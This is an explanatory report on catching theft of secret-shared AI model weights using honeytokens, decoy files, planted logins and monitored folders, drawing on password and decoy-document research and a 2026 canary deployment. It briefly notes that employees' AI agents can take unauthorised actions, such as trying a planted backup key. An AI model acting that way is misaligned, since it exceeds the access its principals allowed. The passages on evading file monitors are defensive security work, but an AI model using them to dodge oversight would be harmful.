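# Honeytokens and decoy shares for detecting the theft of secret-shared model weights

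## What is a weight share, and why can copying one go unnoticed?

Secret sharing is a cryptographic method that splits data into random-looking pieces, called shares. A chosen number of shares together reconstruct the data, and any smaller number reveal nothing about it. A developer can split an AI model's weights this way and give each share to a different host, an organisation or machine that stores the share and computes with it. No single host can then read the model. But hosts can pool their shares by copying them and combining the copies elsewhere. This can go unnoticed because the computation they run together continues as before. Security teams have long planted honeytokens, pieces of data that nobody has a legitimate reason to use, to catch thieves who leave no other trace. It is much less clear whether such traps, or secret alterations to the shares, could expose pooling.

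A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts until the model performs well. A large language model has billions or trillions of them, arranged in matrices, and they hold most of what the developer paid for. In its study of how to protect weights, RAND (2024), the American policy research organisation, cited training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who has the weights avoids that cost. According to RAND, the thief can then run the model without the developer's restrictions or monitoring, and needs only enough computing power and the model's architecture, which the weights may reveal.

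Despite those stakes, model owners may use outside hosts to save money. *SLIP-SEC* (2025), a paper on dividing models between trusted and untrusted machines, says economic pressure pushes owners to move computation onto less secure hardware. A developer may also distrust its own staff. If no machine holds the readable model, no administrator acting alone can steal it.

### Splitting a weight

Additive secret sharing splits a weight into shares that add up to it. To keep the arithmetic small, suppose the weight is the whole number 37 and the developer works modulo 100, keeping only the last two digits of any result. The developer draws a random number from 0 to 99, say 81, and gives it to host A. Host B gets the number that brings the total to 37, which is 56 because 81 + 56 = 137 and the last two digits are 37.

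Host A's 81 is no help in guessing the weight. If the weight were 12, host B would hold 31; if it were 90, host B would hold 9. Every possible weight goes with exactly one value of the missing share, and all those values are equally likely. The same holds for host B's 56. Paterson and Stinson (2019), in *On the equivalence of authentication codes and robust (2, 2)-threshold schemes*, write the condition as

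Prob[s | v₁] = Prob[s | v₂] = Prob[s],

where s is the secret and v₁ and v₂ are the shares. Whatever someone believed about the weight before seeing one share, they should believe exactly the same afterwards. More computing power doesn't help, since a single share contains no information about the weight to extract.

Real systems use bigger numbers. *FuseFSS* (Ma, Li and Schmid, 2026), a system in which two servers run language models on secret-shared data, scales each fractional value up by a power of two, rounds it to a whole number and works modulo 2ⁿ instead of 100. Sharing a whole model this way, with fresh randomness for every weight, gives each host a file that looks like noise and has one entry per weight. With 64-bit entries, each host's file for a trillion-weight model would be about eight terabytes. The model's layer sizes and architecture usually stay visible in such systems,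 according to *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* (Das, Azad and Saxena, 2026), a review of 62 of them.

A sharing is the full set of shares from one run of the splitting procedure, and shares from different sharings can't be combined to recover the weights. Suppose the developer splits 37 again and gets 12 and 25. Either pair adds up to 37, but 81 from the old pair and 25 from the new one add up to 6. If the developer splits the weights afresh every month and the hosts really delete the old files, a thief must therefore copy both shares before the next split. A copy taken from host A in March is useless with one taken from host B in June, but two hosts that copy their shares in the same week can still combine them.

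Additive sharing needs every share, so losing one disk makes the model unrecoverable. In threshold sharing, any t of the n shares are enough to recover the secret, and t − 1 shares reveal nothing about it. The usual construction, which Adi Shamir published in 1979, hides the secret in a polynomial. For t = 2, the polynomial is a straight line that starts at the secret and has a random slope. For example, if the secret is 37 and the slope is 45, the line's heights at positions 1, 2 and 3 are 82, 26 and 71, working modulo 101 (the method needs a prime number). Each of three hosts stores one of these heights. Any two points determine the line and therefore the secret, while a single point leaves every possible secret equally likely. The model can now survive the loss of one host, but a thief needs the shares from only two of the three.

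### Computing without putting the shares together

A developer could use secret sharing only for storage and rebuild the weights whenever the model has to run. But then some machine holds the readable model the whole time the model is running. In a more ambitious arrangement, the hosts run the model directly on the shares.

The hosts can triple the secret weight without exchanging messages. Each host triples its own share, so 81 becomes 43 and 56 becomes 68, and these add up to 11 modulo 100, the last two digits of 3 × 37. Multiplying two secret numbers takes more work, and running a model on a user's private input requires doing it constantly. The standard method, which *SecureRouter* (2026) also uses, relies on a triple of random numbers a, b and c, with c = ab, that someone prepares and splits among the hosts in advance. The example below works modulo 100, with a weight x of 37 and an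 input y of 5.

| | x | y | a | b | c | Sends x − a | Sends y − b | Share of xy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Host A | 81 | 60 | 13 | 50 | 31 | 68 | 10 | 61 |
| Host B | 56 | 45 | 7 | 59 | 49 | 49 | 86 | 24 |
| Total | 37 | 5 | 20 | 9 | 80 | 17 | 96 | 85 |

Each host subtracts its shares of a and b from its shares of x and y and sends the differences to the other. Both hosts then add up the differences to get 17 for x − a and 96 for y − b. Each takes its share of c and adds 17 times its share of b and 96 times its share of a, and host A alone also adds 17 × 96. The results, 61 and 24, are shares of 85, which is 37 × 5 with the hundred dropped. Neither host has learned x or y, because 17 and 96 are secrets minus random numbers that neither host knows. The random numbers have to be new each time because, as Ma and colleagues point out, if two secrets were masked with the same random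 number, anyone could subtract the published values and learn the difference between the secrets.

Such computation is still far too slow for large models. Das and colleagues report 164 seconds per token (a word or part of one) for three hosts running a 7-billion-parameter model on shares, and project about 27 minutes per token at 70 billion. The largest model in their review under conventional cryptographic protection has 13 billion parameters, a record from 2024, while public models have passed a trillion. They count 49 systems that protect both the input and the weights, but in many of these the provider keeps the complete weights and only the customer can't see them. A related technique is already faster. De Poorter (2026) announced in *Bel-0 never sees your prompt. It still knows the answer* that the company Belfort runs an 8-billion-parameter model at two tokens per second on encrypted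 prompts. This protects the user's prompt but does not split the weights.

There appears to be no public account of a frontier developer serving a model from secret-shared weights. OpenAI's pilot of private inference relies on isolated hardware (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference*), as does the equivalent from the Canadian developer Cohere (Kerner, 2026, *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*). For now, defenders can plan for the theft of weight shares but have no known cases to study.

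### Why pooling leaves the protocol unchanged

Suppose host A's administrator copies the file containing 81 onto a spare disk. At the next multiplication, host A still sends 68 and 10, because the original file and the random numbers have not changed. Host B's administrator copies the file containing 56, and host B still sends 49 and 86. The two administrators then add 81 and 56 on a laptop to recover the weight. An auditor with a record of every message between the hosts could not detect the copying from it, however carefully they analyzed it, because two honest hosts would have sent the same messages.

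Stricter protocols do not solve this problem. Of the 62 systems that Das and colleagues reviewed, 55 assume that hosts follow the protocol but may try to learn what they can from the data they receive. Only four add checks against hosts that break the protocol, for instance by sending false values. The robust schemes that Paterson and Stinson study limit the chance that a player can alter a share and have the wrong secret accepted. Neither kind of check detects someone who copies a share but otherwise follows the protocol.

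Dziembowski, Faust and colleagues write in *Secret Sharing with Snitching* (2024) that once t holders send each other their shares, the scheme is no longer secure, and the dealer, who split the secret, cannot tell that this happened unless she can watch the channel between them. They explain that the dealer cannot solve this by signing every share so that a signed share in the wrong hands would prove a leak, because the colluders can strip off the signatures and pass on the bare numbers. The colluders can also rebuild the secret through a joint computation of the kind described above, without seeing each other's shares.

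Their own scheme makes colluders fear each other, because rebuilding the secret early leaves at least one participant able to prove the others' guilt to a judge, such as a program on a blockchain that holds everyone's deposits. In *Disincentivize Collusion in Verifiable Secret Sharing*, Gong, Kate and colleagues try, among others, a simpler rule that rewards the first party to prove it knows the secret and fines all the rest. That rule can fine hosts that did nothing wrong, so they design a second one to avoid this. Both approaches need at least one colluder who would rather take the reward than keep quiet. Neither helps when one person or agency controls enough hosts to rebuild the secret, because there is no other colluder to report it.

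Copying can leave traces outside the protocol. Eight terabytes take time to move, and RAND counts the size of frontier models as an advantage for defenders because it makes unauthorised copying easier to monitor. This advantage is real against an outsider but much smaller against the host, which runs the disks, the network and the logs, and has legitimate reasons to copy large files, such as backups.

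### Four positions a thief may hold

How much a thief can see and copy depends on where in the system they have access. RAND lists 38 ways to attack model weights, and its interviewees broadly agreed that insiders, people who misuse their legitimate access, are a significant risk.

A masquerader uses another person's stolen access. They may have tricked an employee out of a password or found one exposed, and they can copy anything the employee's account can read, which may include the share. Their main disadvantage is that they don't know the system well. They have to search to find out which directory matters and how the host names its files, and they may not know that the weights are split until they open a file and find noise. To recover the model, they must then break into enough other hosts before the weights are next re-split.

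An ordinary employee already knows the project names and how the workplace operates, and perhaps which colleagues look after which systems. What they can copy depends on their job: someone who maintains backups may be able to read the share, while someone in sales probably can't. Employees may also come across a forgotten complete copy of the weights, which makes the splitting pointless. The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, says weights sometimes still sit on researchers' own hardware. Prosecutors recently accused an employee of a frontier developer of spying. Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Charged With Bugging Conference Room* reports the arrest of a former product engineer whom they accuse of hiding a recorder in an executive meeting room, allegedly to capture confidential conversations about the company's technology. There is no mention of weights.

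A host's administrator can see nearly everything on that host. Cohere's *Security Model* states that an infrastructure provider can read anything in a host's memory unless special hardware encrypts it. The administrator can therefore see which file the serving program loads and copy that one from disk or memory, along with the random triples and every message that arrives. They may be able to switch off logging while doing so. The copied share is noise on its own, but it can become useful if combined with a matching share, which remains possible for as long as the other hosts keep their shares from the same sharing.

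Administrators of several hosts who act together do not have to wait. Once t of them cooperate, they have the model, and they can check this offline by combining their copies and seeing whether the result produces sensible text. They can also compare file names, sizes and loading times. Getting this much access is easier than it sounds. If a developer places its "separate" hosts with one cloud company, and nothing encrypts their memory, a single privileged employee there may be able to read all of them. A spy agency that plants or bribes one administrator at each host gets the same access.

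Against a thief in either of those last two positions, evidence that the developer starts to collect after the theft will probably come too late, or come from logs that the thief controls. But the developer can act before the theft, because it decides what is on the hosts' disks. It can put a false file next to the share or make small secret changes to the share itself. To be useful, whatever it plants must be something that a thief would take and that would later reveal the theft.

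## What must be true of a decoy for it to raise an alarm?

Honeytokens grew out of honeypots, computers that an organisation sets up only for intruders to attack. Nobody has a legitimate reason to connect to a honeypot, so nearly every connection deserves attention. Lance Spitzner (2003), in *HoneyTokens*, contrasted the 5,000 alerts a day that many organisations got from ordinary detection systems with the five or ten they might get from a honeypot. Replying to Spitzner on a mailing list in February 2003, Augusto Paes de Barros suggested that accounts and documents could also serve as traps. He called them honeytokens, which he described as "information that shouldn't be flowing over the network". The same day, Spitzner (2003), in *Protocol Anomaly Detection IDS*, proposed putting a long, unique tracking number in a fake payroll document and setting the network sensors to look for that number.

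Spitzner defined a honeytoken as "a honeypot that is not a computer" in *Honeytokens: The Other Honeypot* (Symantec, July 2003). It can be a card number, a spreadsheet, a database entry or a login. He said the practice was much older than the word. He had read of map-makers who added invented roads to catch competitors copying their maps, and Cliff Stoll had planted files to track a German hacker. Spitzner also warned that an alert doesn't prove bad intent, since a confused employee may open the wrong file.

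### When a decoy can report

A honeytoken reveals a theft only if someone is watching when the thief does something with it. Spitzner's examples cover three such moments.

Reading or copying a decoy in storage can be enough to raise an alarm. Spitzner imagines a hospital that adds a medical record for "John F. Kennedy" to its database. The hospital has no such patient, so any employee who opens the record is probably snooping. Whoever runs the storage can detect the access through the database's log or the operating system's record of file reads. This would be the ideal alarm for weight shares, because it detects the copying itself, before anyone pools the shares. But it depends on a log that the host's own administrator controls.

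A decoy can also raise an alarm when someone uses it against a monitored service. For example, an email to the chief financial officer might contain a login for a finance server that is really a honeypot. The organisation that runs the honeypot watches for attempts to log in, and it can be a different organisation from the one that stores the email. Disabling the mail server's logs would then not prevent the alarm. But a thief who copies the whole mailbox and never tries the login triggers no alarm. Spitzner suggested planting a different login in each executive's mailbox, so that the login someone tries shows whose email they have been reading.

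Finally, the decoy may turn up somewhere the defender can look. Spitzner (2003), in *Honeytokens and detection*, proposed adding fake card numbers to a customer database and setting network sensors to look for them. The network's operator can watch for the decoy this way, or someone can search the places where stolen data surfaces, as a map-maker might check a rival's map for the invented road. Detection works only if the thief sends the data past the sensor in readable form or publishes it. Encrypting the file first defeats a sensor that looks for a particular number. For stolen weights, the places to search would be public copies of the model and services that run it.

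The later the alarm comes, the less a dishonest host can do to suppress it. But a later alarm also depends on the thief taking more steps, and the thief may never take the one that triggers it.

### Hiding which item is real

In *A Bodyguard of Lies* (2014), Ari Juels sets out two conditions for decoys in a set of n objects of which only one, number j, is real. Indistinguishability requires the decoys to come from a probability distribution close to the one that produced the real object. Secrecy requires that j be stored apart from the set, because anyone who finds it with the objects can ignore the decoys. Juels invokes Kerckhoffs's principle, that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. The thief may know that there are decoys and how the defender makes them, but must not learn j.

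The difficulty of making a decoy indistinguishable from the real object depends on what it imitates. Juels counts card numbers and cryptographic keys among the easier cases because they come from a mathematically well-defined distribution. Convincing emails are much harder to produce. A share of the weights is also an easy case because each entry is a uniformly random number, so a random number generator can produce a decoy whose contents have exactly the same distribution as a real share's.

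Secrecy is the harder condition to meet for shares. In Juels's scheme, only the real object's user and the honeychecker may know j, the real object's position among the decoys. The honeychecker is a separate system that raises the alarm when someone selects a decoy. A person can remember which password is theirs, but the user of a share is the program that runs the model, and a host's administrator can learn j by seeing which file the program loads.

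### Honeywords and the honeychecker

The best-studied example is a scheme for passwords. Websites usually store a hash of each password, the output of a function that is easy to compute and hard to reverse. A thief who steals the file of hashes can guess passwords offline, hash each guess and look for a match. They can then log in as the user, and the login looks ordinary. *Honeywords* (Juels and Rivest, 2013) proposes storing 20 hashes for each user, 19 of them made from fake passwords called honeywords.

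With four words instead of 20, Alice's list might be river7stone, mice3blind, gold5rings and lamp2green. Her real password, mice3blind, is in position 2. When she chooses it, the login server generates the other three, shuffles the list, stores the four hashes and sends the honeychecker the message "Set: Alice, 2". The server does not store the position.

Suppose a thief steals the file, cracks all four hashes and tries gold5rings. The login server finds a match in position 3 and sends "Check: Alice, 3". The honeychecker compares 3 with 2 and raises the alarm. It can block the login, or let it proceed and alert an administrator without the thief finding out. If someone types a word that isn't on the list, the login simply fails.

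The honeychecker stores only small whole numbers, so a thief who breaks into it alone learns no passwords. A thief who breaks into both machines can ignore the honeywords, but the site is then no worse off than if it had never used them. Juels and Rivest also assume that the thief doesn't stay in the system. A thief who stayed could watch Alice type her password, or change the login program so that it stopped sending Check messages. The assumption suits a masquerader who takes a file and leaves, but not a host's administrator, who works on the system every day.

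### The thief's best guess

A thief with a cracked list will try to work out which word is real. Let U(s) be the probability that a user chooses the word s, and G(s) the probability that the site's generator produces it. For word j to be the real one, the user must have chosen it and the generator must have produced all the others. The likelihood of this is

U(wⱼ) × (the product of G over all the other words) = C × U(wⱼ)/G(wⱼ),

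where C is the product of G over the entire list. C is the same whichever word is real, so the thief should pick the word with the highest ratio U(s)/G(s). The example below uses invented probabilities, with one password borrowed from Juels and Rivest.

| Word | U: a user chooses it | G: the generator produces it | U/G | Chance that it is real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sunshine1 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 500 | 0.5 | 0.05% |
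| gold5rings | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 1 million | 0.1 | 0.01% |
| NewtonSaid:F=ma | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 1 trillion | 1,000 | 99.94% |

People choose sunshine1 a million times more often than the physics joke, yet the thief should guess the joke, because the generator would almost never produce it. If the generator produced every password exactly as often as users choose it, the ratio of the two frequencies would always be 1. A thief choosing among 20 words would then have a 5% chance of picking the right one and a 95% chance of setting off the alarm.

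Real generators fall well short of this. *When AI Defeats Password Deception!* (2024) cites tests of the original methods in which attackers succeeded 29% to 68% of the time, depending on the scenario. In *The Impact of Exposed Passwords on Honeyword Efficacy*, Huang, Bauer and Reiter (2023) gave the attacker the user's passwords from other sites. Against 19 honeywords from the best generator they tested, this attacker got in without raising an alarm 54% of the time.

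That generator did well because its honeywords closely resembled the real password, but the resemblance also made them easier to guess. Someone who knew the password but had never stolen the file could guess a honeyword within 1,000 attempts 89% of the time, and so trigger a false alarm. A site that resets everyone's password after each alarm would be easy to disrupt this way. Wang and Reiter (2024) say in *Bernoulli Honeywords* that it has been difficult to make honeywords both plausible and hard to guess using generators based on rules of thumb.

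Most of this trouble comes from imitating human taste, which shares don't involve, so passwords generated by a password manager are a closer parallel. Huang and colleagues found that only honeywords from the same generator, with the same settings, could fool an attacker. A website has to infer those settings from a single password, while an attacker may have several to learn from. A developer making decoy shares already knows the settings because it generated the real shares. Nor will anyone guess a long random file by accident. The difficulty is that a thief can try every combination of shares on their own computer, whereas someone who steals a list of passwords must eventually try one on the site.

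### Detecting a breach without a secret list

A honeychecker is one more machine to protect, and a site that can keep it safe might have been able to keep the password file safe too. Wang and Reiter make this objection in *Using Amnesia to Detect Credential Database Breaches* (2021) and offer a design that needs no secret list, so even the site has no record of which password is real.

Suppose Alice's entry contains her real password and 48 honeywords. The site marks some of these words, always including the one entered when the marks were last set or redrawn. Anyone who enters a marked word gets in, while entering an unmarked word from the list raises the alarm. After each successful login, the site redraws the marks with some probability. When it does, it always marks the word just entered and gives each of the others, say, a 30% chance of being marked.

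A thief who steals the whole entry, marks included, can choose a honeyword with a mark and log in. If the site then redraws the marks, Alice's real password has a 70% chance of losing its own. The next time she logs in, the site refuses her password and detects the breach. In general, the probability that one login by the thief removes the real password's mark is

p(redraw) × (1 − p(mark)).

Detection therefore comes late, if at all, because the alarm can't go off until Alice returns, and by then the thief has already been inside the account. The thief can also log in repeatedly until most of the original marks come back, so the site must limit the number of logins. Stealing the file several times also helps the thief, because the real password has a mark in every copy. With a 30% chance of a mark, about 14 of the 48 honeywords have one in the first copy, about four have one in both of the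 first two, and only about one has a mark in all three, provided that Alice's logins trigger a redraw between copies. A higher chance would leave more honeywords marked in every copy, but it would also make the thief's login less likely to remove the mark from the real password.

Wang and Reiter calculated how much Amnesia limits the strongest attacker in their model. They let the thief log in four times for each login by the user, and assumed that the site would otherwise discover the breach after about eight user logins. With the best settings, Amnesia cut the thief's undetected access to one account by 42%, or by 45% with 64 honeywords. A thief who goes after many accounts is more likely to be detected, since an alarm on any of them exposes the breach.

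Amnesia can't detect the copying of shares, because it relies on the thief's login changing something that the rightful user later encounters, and copying a file changes nothing. A developer could still use it for fake logins planted beside the shares if a real user regularly logged in to the same accounts. But Amnesia also assumes that the thief can only read the site's storage, so the service behind those logins would have to run on a system that the host's administrator can't alter.

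### Believable decoys and detectable ones

Documents are harder to imitate than passwords, and a thief can open them without logging in anywhere. *Baiting Inside Attackers Using Decoy Documents* (Bowen, Hershkop and colleagues, 2009) lists seven properties that a decoy document should have.

| Property | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Believable | The attacker can't tell the decoy from a real document |
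| Enticing | The attacker is as likely to choose it as the documents they came for |
| Conspicuous | The attacker can find it in a few steps; a file on the desktop takes none |
| Detectable | Exploiting it triggers an alert, ideally every time |
| Variable | Having identified some decoys doesn't help the attacker recognise the next |
| Non-interfering | Legitimate users can reach their own files as easily as before |
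| Differentiable | Legitimate users can always tell it from a real document |

They define believability with an experiment. Take one decoy and one real document chosen at random, give both to the attacker, and ask which is real. For a "perfect decoy",

Pr[the attacker picks the real document] = 1/2,

which is what the attacker would achieve by tossing a coin. Bowen and colleagues doubt that anyone can build such a document in practice, especially automatically, but they use it as a target. The attacker in this experiment may use only the information in the two documents. A file of random numbers beside a real share passes easily, and may still fool nobody who can see which of the two the program loads.

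Some of the properties conflict. Voris, Jermyn and colleagues point out in *Bait and Snitch* that a decoy has to look real to the thief but obviously fake to the owner. To achieve both, they rely on owners knowing their own files better than a masquerader does. They also include shelf life as a property, because a thief who wants the newest data will lose interest in a decoy with an old date.

A decoy's detectability is the probability that taking it triggers an alert, and it doesn't depend on how believable the decoy is. The chance of catching a thief is the chance that they take the decoy multiplied by its detectability. A decoy that 90% of thieves take but that triggers an alert only 10% of the time catches 9% of them, while a less believable one that 30% take and that always triggers an alert catches 30%.

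A decoy's contents may not matter. Bowen and colleagues note that a thief may have to open a document to judge whether it is genuine, and that opening it can be enough to trigger the alert. Voris and colleagues therefore prioritize a realistic file name and date, which the thief sees first.

Adding an alarm can also make a decoy less believable. Bowen and colleagues, among other devices, put beacons in their documents. A beacon is hidden content that contacts a monitoring server when someone opens the file. A careful thief can search a file for a beacon before opening it, and if every decoy contains the same one, finding it once exposes them all. A decoy share contains only random numbers, so the thief has no beacon to find, but the share can't contact a server either. Any alarm has to come from a log on the host, a login planted nearby or someone who later recognises the numbers.

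## Which planted files and credentials could catch someone copying shares?

Suppose a developer splits a model's weights into three shares, any two of which recover the weights, and gives one share to each of three companies, hosts A, B and C. Each host's serving program loads its share from a folder when it starts. The developer also runs a small monitoring server that none of the hosts can log in to. The developer could plant four things near host A's share, and their equivalents on the other two hosts.

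| Planted on host A | What sets off the alarm | Whose records it needs | Whom it could catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Login to host B | Someone tries the login | Host B's, or the developer's if it runs the login server | Masquerader, employee, host A's administrator acting alone |
| Key to a backup store | Someone uses the key | The cloud company's | Masquerader, employee, host A's administrator acting alone |
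| Document with a beacon | Someone opens it online in a suitable program | The developer's | Masquerader, perhaps an employee |
| Folder under monitoring | Someone opens or copies it through the operating system | Host A's | Masquerader, employee |

None of them is likely to catch administrators of two hosts who simply exchange their shares.

### A fake login to another host

A thief with host A's share needs a second one, so a way into host B is probably the most tempting thing on host A. The developer creates an account on host B with no access to anything and saves its key on host A in a connection named, say, "host-b-sync".

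The thief copies the key on Monday and tries it on Wednesday. Host B's login service records the time, account name and source network address of the attempt and sends them to the monitoring server, which alerts the developer. Since the developer planted that key only on host A, someone has almost certainly read host A's storage. The alert doesn't show that they also took the share, but it would be reckless to assume they didn't. The developer can split the weights into new shares the same day and have the hosts delete the old ones, in case the thief hasn't yet reached a second old share.

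A masquerader is the most likely to try the planted login, because they are exploring a system they don't know. An employee who can read the folder might try it too, unless they know that nobody uses it. Host A's administrator, if acting alone, also needs a second share and may have no other way to get one.

The alert also depends on host B, whose administrator could delete the record before it leaves the host. The developer can avoid this by pointing the saved connection at its own machine, disguised as host B's maintenance server.

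### Keys to an empty backup store

A backup store would tempt a thief because it might contain all three shares. The developer opens an account with a cloud company that runs none of the hosts, leaves the account empty and puts an access key for it in a backup configuration file on host A. When the thief uses the key from a laptop, the cloud company logs the request. The monitoring server reads that log every few minutes and looks up where the developer planted the key. Everything after the theft happens outside host A, so nobody there can suppress the alarm.

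The developer can also replace the planted keys each time it re-splits the weights. If a thief tries the March key in June, they must have read the disk in March or a backup from that month, so the developer knows which set of shares the thief may have copied.

The fake key has to be somewhere the thief will pick it up. According to the security newsletter tl;dr sec, Alessandro Brucato of the decoy company Tracebit released a free tool that plants fake cloud keys and login keys in systems that build software. It puts them in the standard credentials files and in environment variables, the settings that the operating system passes to a program when it starts. A weight host could do the same. Environment variables are held in the running program's memory, so an administrator who copied the share from memory instead of from disk might take the fake key with it.

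A decoy login can open an account on a service the defender doesn't run. Bowen and colleagues at Columbia University planted passwords to real Gmail accounts in their decoy documents. Their monitor logged in to each account and read the network addresses in Gmail's list of the last five visits. It raised an alert if it found an address other than its own, or if it couldn't log in, because a thief might have changed the password.

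### Documents with beacons

A thief who doesn't understand the installation may want to read a document called "Restoring the model from its shares". In Bowen and colleagues' design, a Word document contains a link to a hidden image on the monitoring server, and a PDF contains a short JavaScript program that contacts the server. When the thief opens either file, their own computer sends the server a request containing a code unique to that document. The server then has the time, the thief's network address and which document was opened, without any help from the host.

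Whether a beacon document works depends on the thief's software. Bowen and colleagues sent beacon documents to people across the internet and asked them to open the files.

| Document | Program that opened it | Tests | Beacon reached the server |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDF | Adobe's reader, on Windows or Mac | 11 | 11 |
| PDF | Preview on Mac, Evince on Linux | 2 | 0 |
| Word | Microsoft Word, on Windows or Mac | 11 | 10 |
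| Word | Google Docs, OpenOffice | 2 | 0 |

The paper lists four of the Word tests under Adobe, presumably by mistake. The PDF beacons failed in readers that don't run JavaScript. Both tests on Linux also failed, and people who work with model weights often use Linux. Each failure comes from a single test of 2009 software, so the exact pattern may no longer hold, but a beacon still needs a program that will contact a server without prompting the user. A thief can defeat every beacon by opening the documents on a computer with no internet connection.

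An administrator has little reason to open such a document in the first place, since they already know how the host works.

### A folder that nobody should open

A monitored folder lets the developer detect the copying itself, unlike a login, key or document. The developer creates a folder called "shares-old" on host A, fills it with random numbers and sets the operating system to record every program that opens anything inside.

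If an employee copies the whole model directory, the monitor reports the user, the program and the time to the monitoring server when the copying program opens the first file in "shares-old". Copying eight terabytes at a gigabyte per second takes more than two hours, so the alert could arrive while the real share is still being copied.

Host A's administrator can avoid all this. Switching off the monitor would alert the developer if the monitor normally sent a signal every minute, but the administrator can also leave it running and read the disk directly. The monitor records requests to open files, but a program with full privileges can read the disk's raw contents without opening any file on it, then rebuild the files on another machine. If host A is a rented virtual machine, the cloud company's staff can copy its entire virtual disk without involving the operating system on which the monitor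 runs. In both cases the monitor keeps sending its signal every minute.

Encrypting the disk doesn't help much, because the administrator can find the decryption key in the serving program's memory. Sending each log entry off the machine immediately is worthwhile because the administrator can't then erase it, but copying the raw disk creates no log entry.

That raw copy contains the fake login and the backup key. If the administrator tries either one, host B or the cloud company records the attempt as it would for any other thief. A developer worried about its hosts' own staff should therefore put most of its effort into credentials for other systems, though these catch only an administrator who tries to use them.

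### The Columbia trial

Bowen and colleagues tried their decoys on real intruders in 2009. They set up Linux machines on the university network with home directories for three invented users, and filled the directories with 50 to 100 files of genuine personal data with the names changed. They placed decoys among these files, with names such as "stolen passwords" and "credit card".

The researchers first waited for attackers who guess passwords automatically, but these attackers only wanted to recruit the machines into botnets, networks of hijacked computers. So the researchers posted the machines' names, usernames and passwords on web forums and chat channels, in messages that looked like a beginner's mistake.

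In the first week, 20 visitors logged in. Almost all of them opened decoys among their first few files. Five set off an alarm: three tried Gmail logins they found in a decoy, one changed the password of a fake Gmail account and one tried a university login. The researchers also saw at least two attempts to copy decoys off the machines, but all the alarms they report came from the logins.

This isn't a 25% detection rate, because some visitors were probably just curious and would never have used a stranger's password. The researchers couldn't tell how many. On the other hand, few organisations keep a file called "stolen passwords", and these visitors had come to look around, whereas a thief who came for a weight share might take it and leave.

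Nearly all the visitors opened decoys, but only a quarter used what was inside. An alarm on opening the files would have caught most of the visitors whom the login alarms missed. The monitored folder may therefore be the better trap for a masquerader, even though it's the easiest one for a host's administrator to avoid.

The visitors were in the position of masqueraders. Bowen and colleagues say they had no good way to test insiders who use their own access, and left that for later work. They also didn't use beacons in the trial, because the machines had no software that could open the documents. Several visitors deleted every file they could, including decoys, and the researchers point out that mass deletion is itself suspicious enough to alert a monitor.

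### Two million prompts

A much larger deployment took place in 2026 on other companies' machines. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) reported that the security company Dragos had planted canary tokens, another name for honeytokens, in two million AI prompts sent to inference providers, companies that run models for paying customers. Like a weight host, an inference provider stores someone else's valuable data on disks that the owner can't inspect.

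In *Dragos*, Cornelißen (2026) describes prompts sent between July and November that contained unique cloud keys, web addresses, machine names and passwords. The keys opened an empty account, and any use of one could be traced to its prompt. *Dragos* reports that intruders broke into at least three providers, the first in mid-July, and that none of the three knew until *Dragos* contacted them.

The news site anoni.net reports in *OpenRouter 背後推論供應商的資料處理事件* (2026) that at two of the three providers, the stolen requests included some sent with a do-not-retain flag. At the third, the intruders took every request the team had sent during several short periods, and someone tried some of the keys within hours. An alarm that quick could let a developer with secret-shared weights re-split them before the thief reached a second host.

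Dragos sells security monitoring and subtitled its post "Your AI supply chain needs canaries", so it has an interest in the result. But OpenRouter, which passes customers' prompts on to many providers and had something to lose, acted on it. The company announced in *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) that it had dropped three providers after its own investigations. It also removed 125 endpoints, the entry points to particular models, from its list of those that don't retain prompts, some only as a precaution. OpenRouter is now adapting the Dragos method for its own testing.

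A smaller finding about resellers may be the most relevant one for weight hosts. On some marketplaces, the cheapest seller handles a customer's request and can read it by turning on logging. The sellers that Dragos traced seemed to be individuals on home internet connections, who tried one after another to log in to a server that the researchers had set up. The planted login exposed them even though they hadn't broken in anywhere and, much like a host's administrator, ran the machine that handled the data.

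They were also opportunists who could benefit from a stranger's password. An administrator recruited by a spy agency to copy one particular file has good reason to leave passwords alone. The figure of "at least three" also doesn't indicate how many thefts Dragos missed, because someone who copied the prompts but never used a key or a link would have set off no alert.

### Accidental alarms

Some of the visitors to the links that Dragos planted may not have been thieves. *OpenRouter 背後推論供應商的資料處理事件* reports that the Chinese AI developer MiniMax said its security software had extracted web addresses from some incoming requests and automatically visited a number of them. MiniMax turned the feature off for the routes concerned and deleted the addresses it had logged. It found no sign, in the requests it checked, that prompts or answers had reached anyone else. Even if that is right, the alarm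 had uncovered a problem other than theft, because the software was processing requests that customers had marked as not to be retained.

A visit to a planted link is therefore weak evidence by itself. A login attempt is stronger evidence, because a program that checks links for viruses wouldn't normally submit a password. But some security scanners test whether the keys they find still work. AI agents may become another source of false alarms. Zeltser (2026), in *Is Cyber Deception a Must-Have This Time?*, notes that employees' agents can take unauthorised actions even when the employee means no harm. An agent asked to repair a failing backup might well find the fake backup key and try it.

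Beacons can also raise false alarms. A file manager that previews a document may load the hidden image, and so may a virus scanner that opens the document in an isolated environment. The monitoring server then receives the same request as it would if a thief opened the document. The network address can help tell these cases apart, because a request from the host's own scanner is much less worrying than one from a home connection in another country.

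Backups are the main problem for the monitored folder. A nightly backup reads every file, so three hosts would produce about 90 alerts a month. The developer could set the monitor to ignore the backup program, but the employee who maintains the backups could then copy the folder through that program unnoticed. Excluding the folder from the backups would avoid the alerts, but it would make the folder stand out to anyone who reads the backup settings.

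Even rare false alarms can far outnumber real ones. If someone tries to steal a share once in ten years and an accident sets off a decoy once a month, there will be 120 false alarms for each attempted theft, and fewer than 1% of alarms will be real. Whether that is tolerable depends on how the developer responds to each alarm. The developer can re-split the weights every time if that is a routine job that takes an hour, but if it means taking the model offline for a day, staff will soon start looking for reasons to dismiss alarms.

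### Official advice and slow adoption

In September 2026 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published its first guidance on decoys. *CISA promotes a fresh way to deter cyberattackers* (Starks, 2026) quotes the agency's Chris Butera, who called them "very low-cost but actually high-fidelity". The guidance treats any interaction with a honeytoken as a strong sign of unauthorised activity. After the MiniMax episode, that seems slightly too confident for links, but reasonable for logins.

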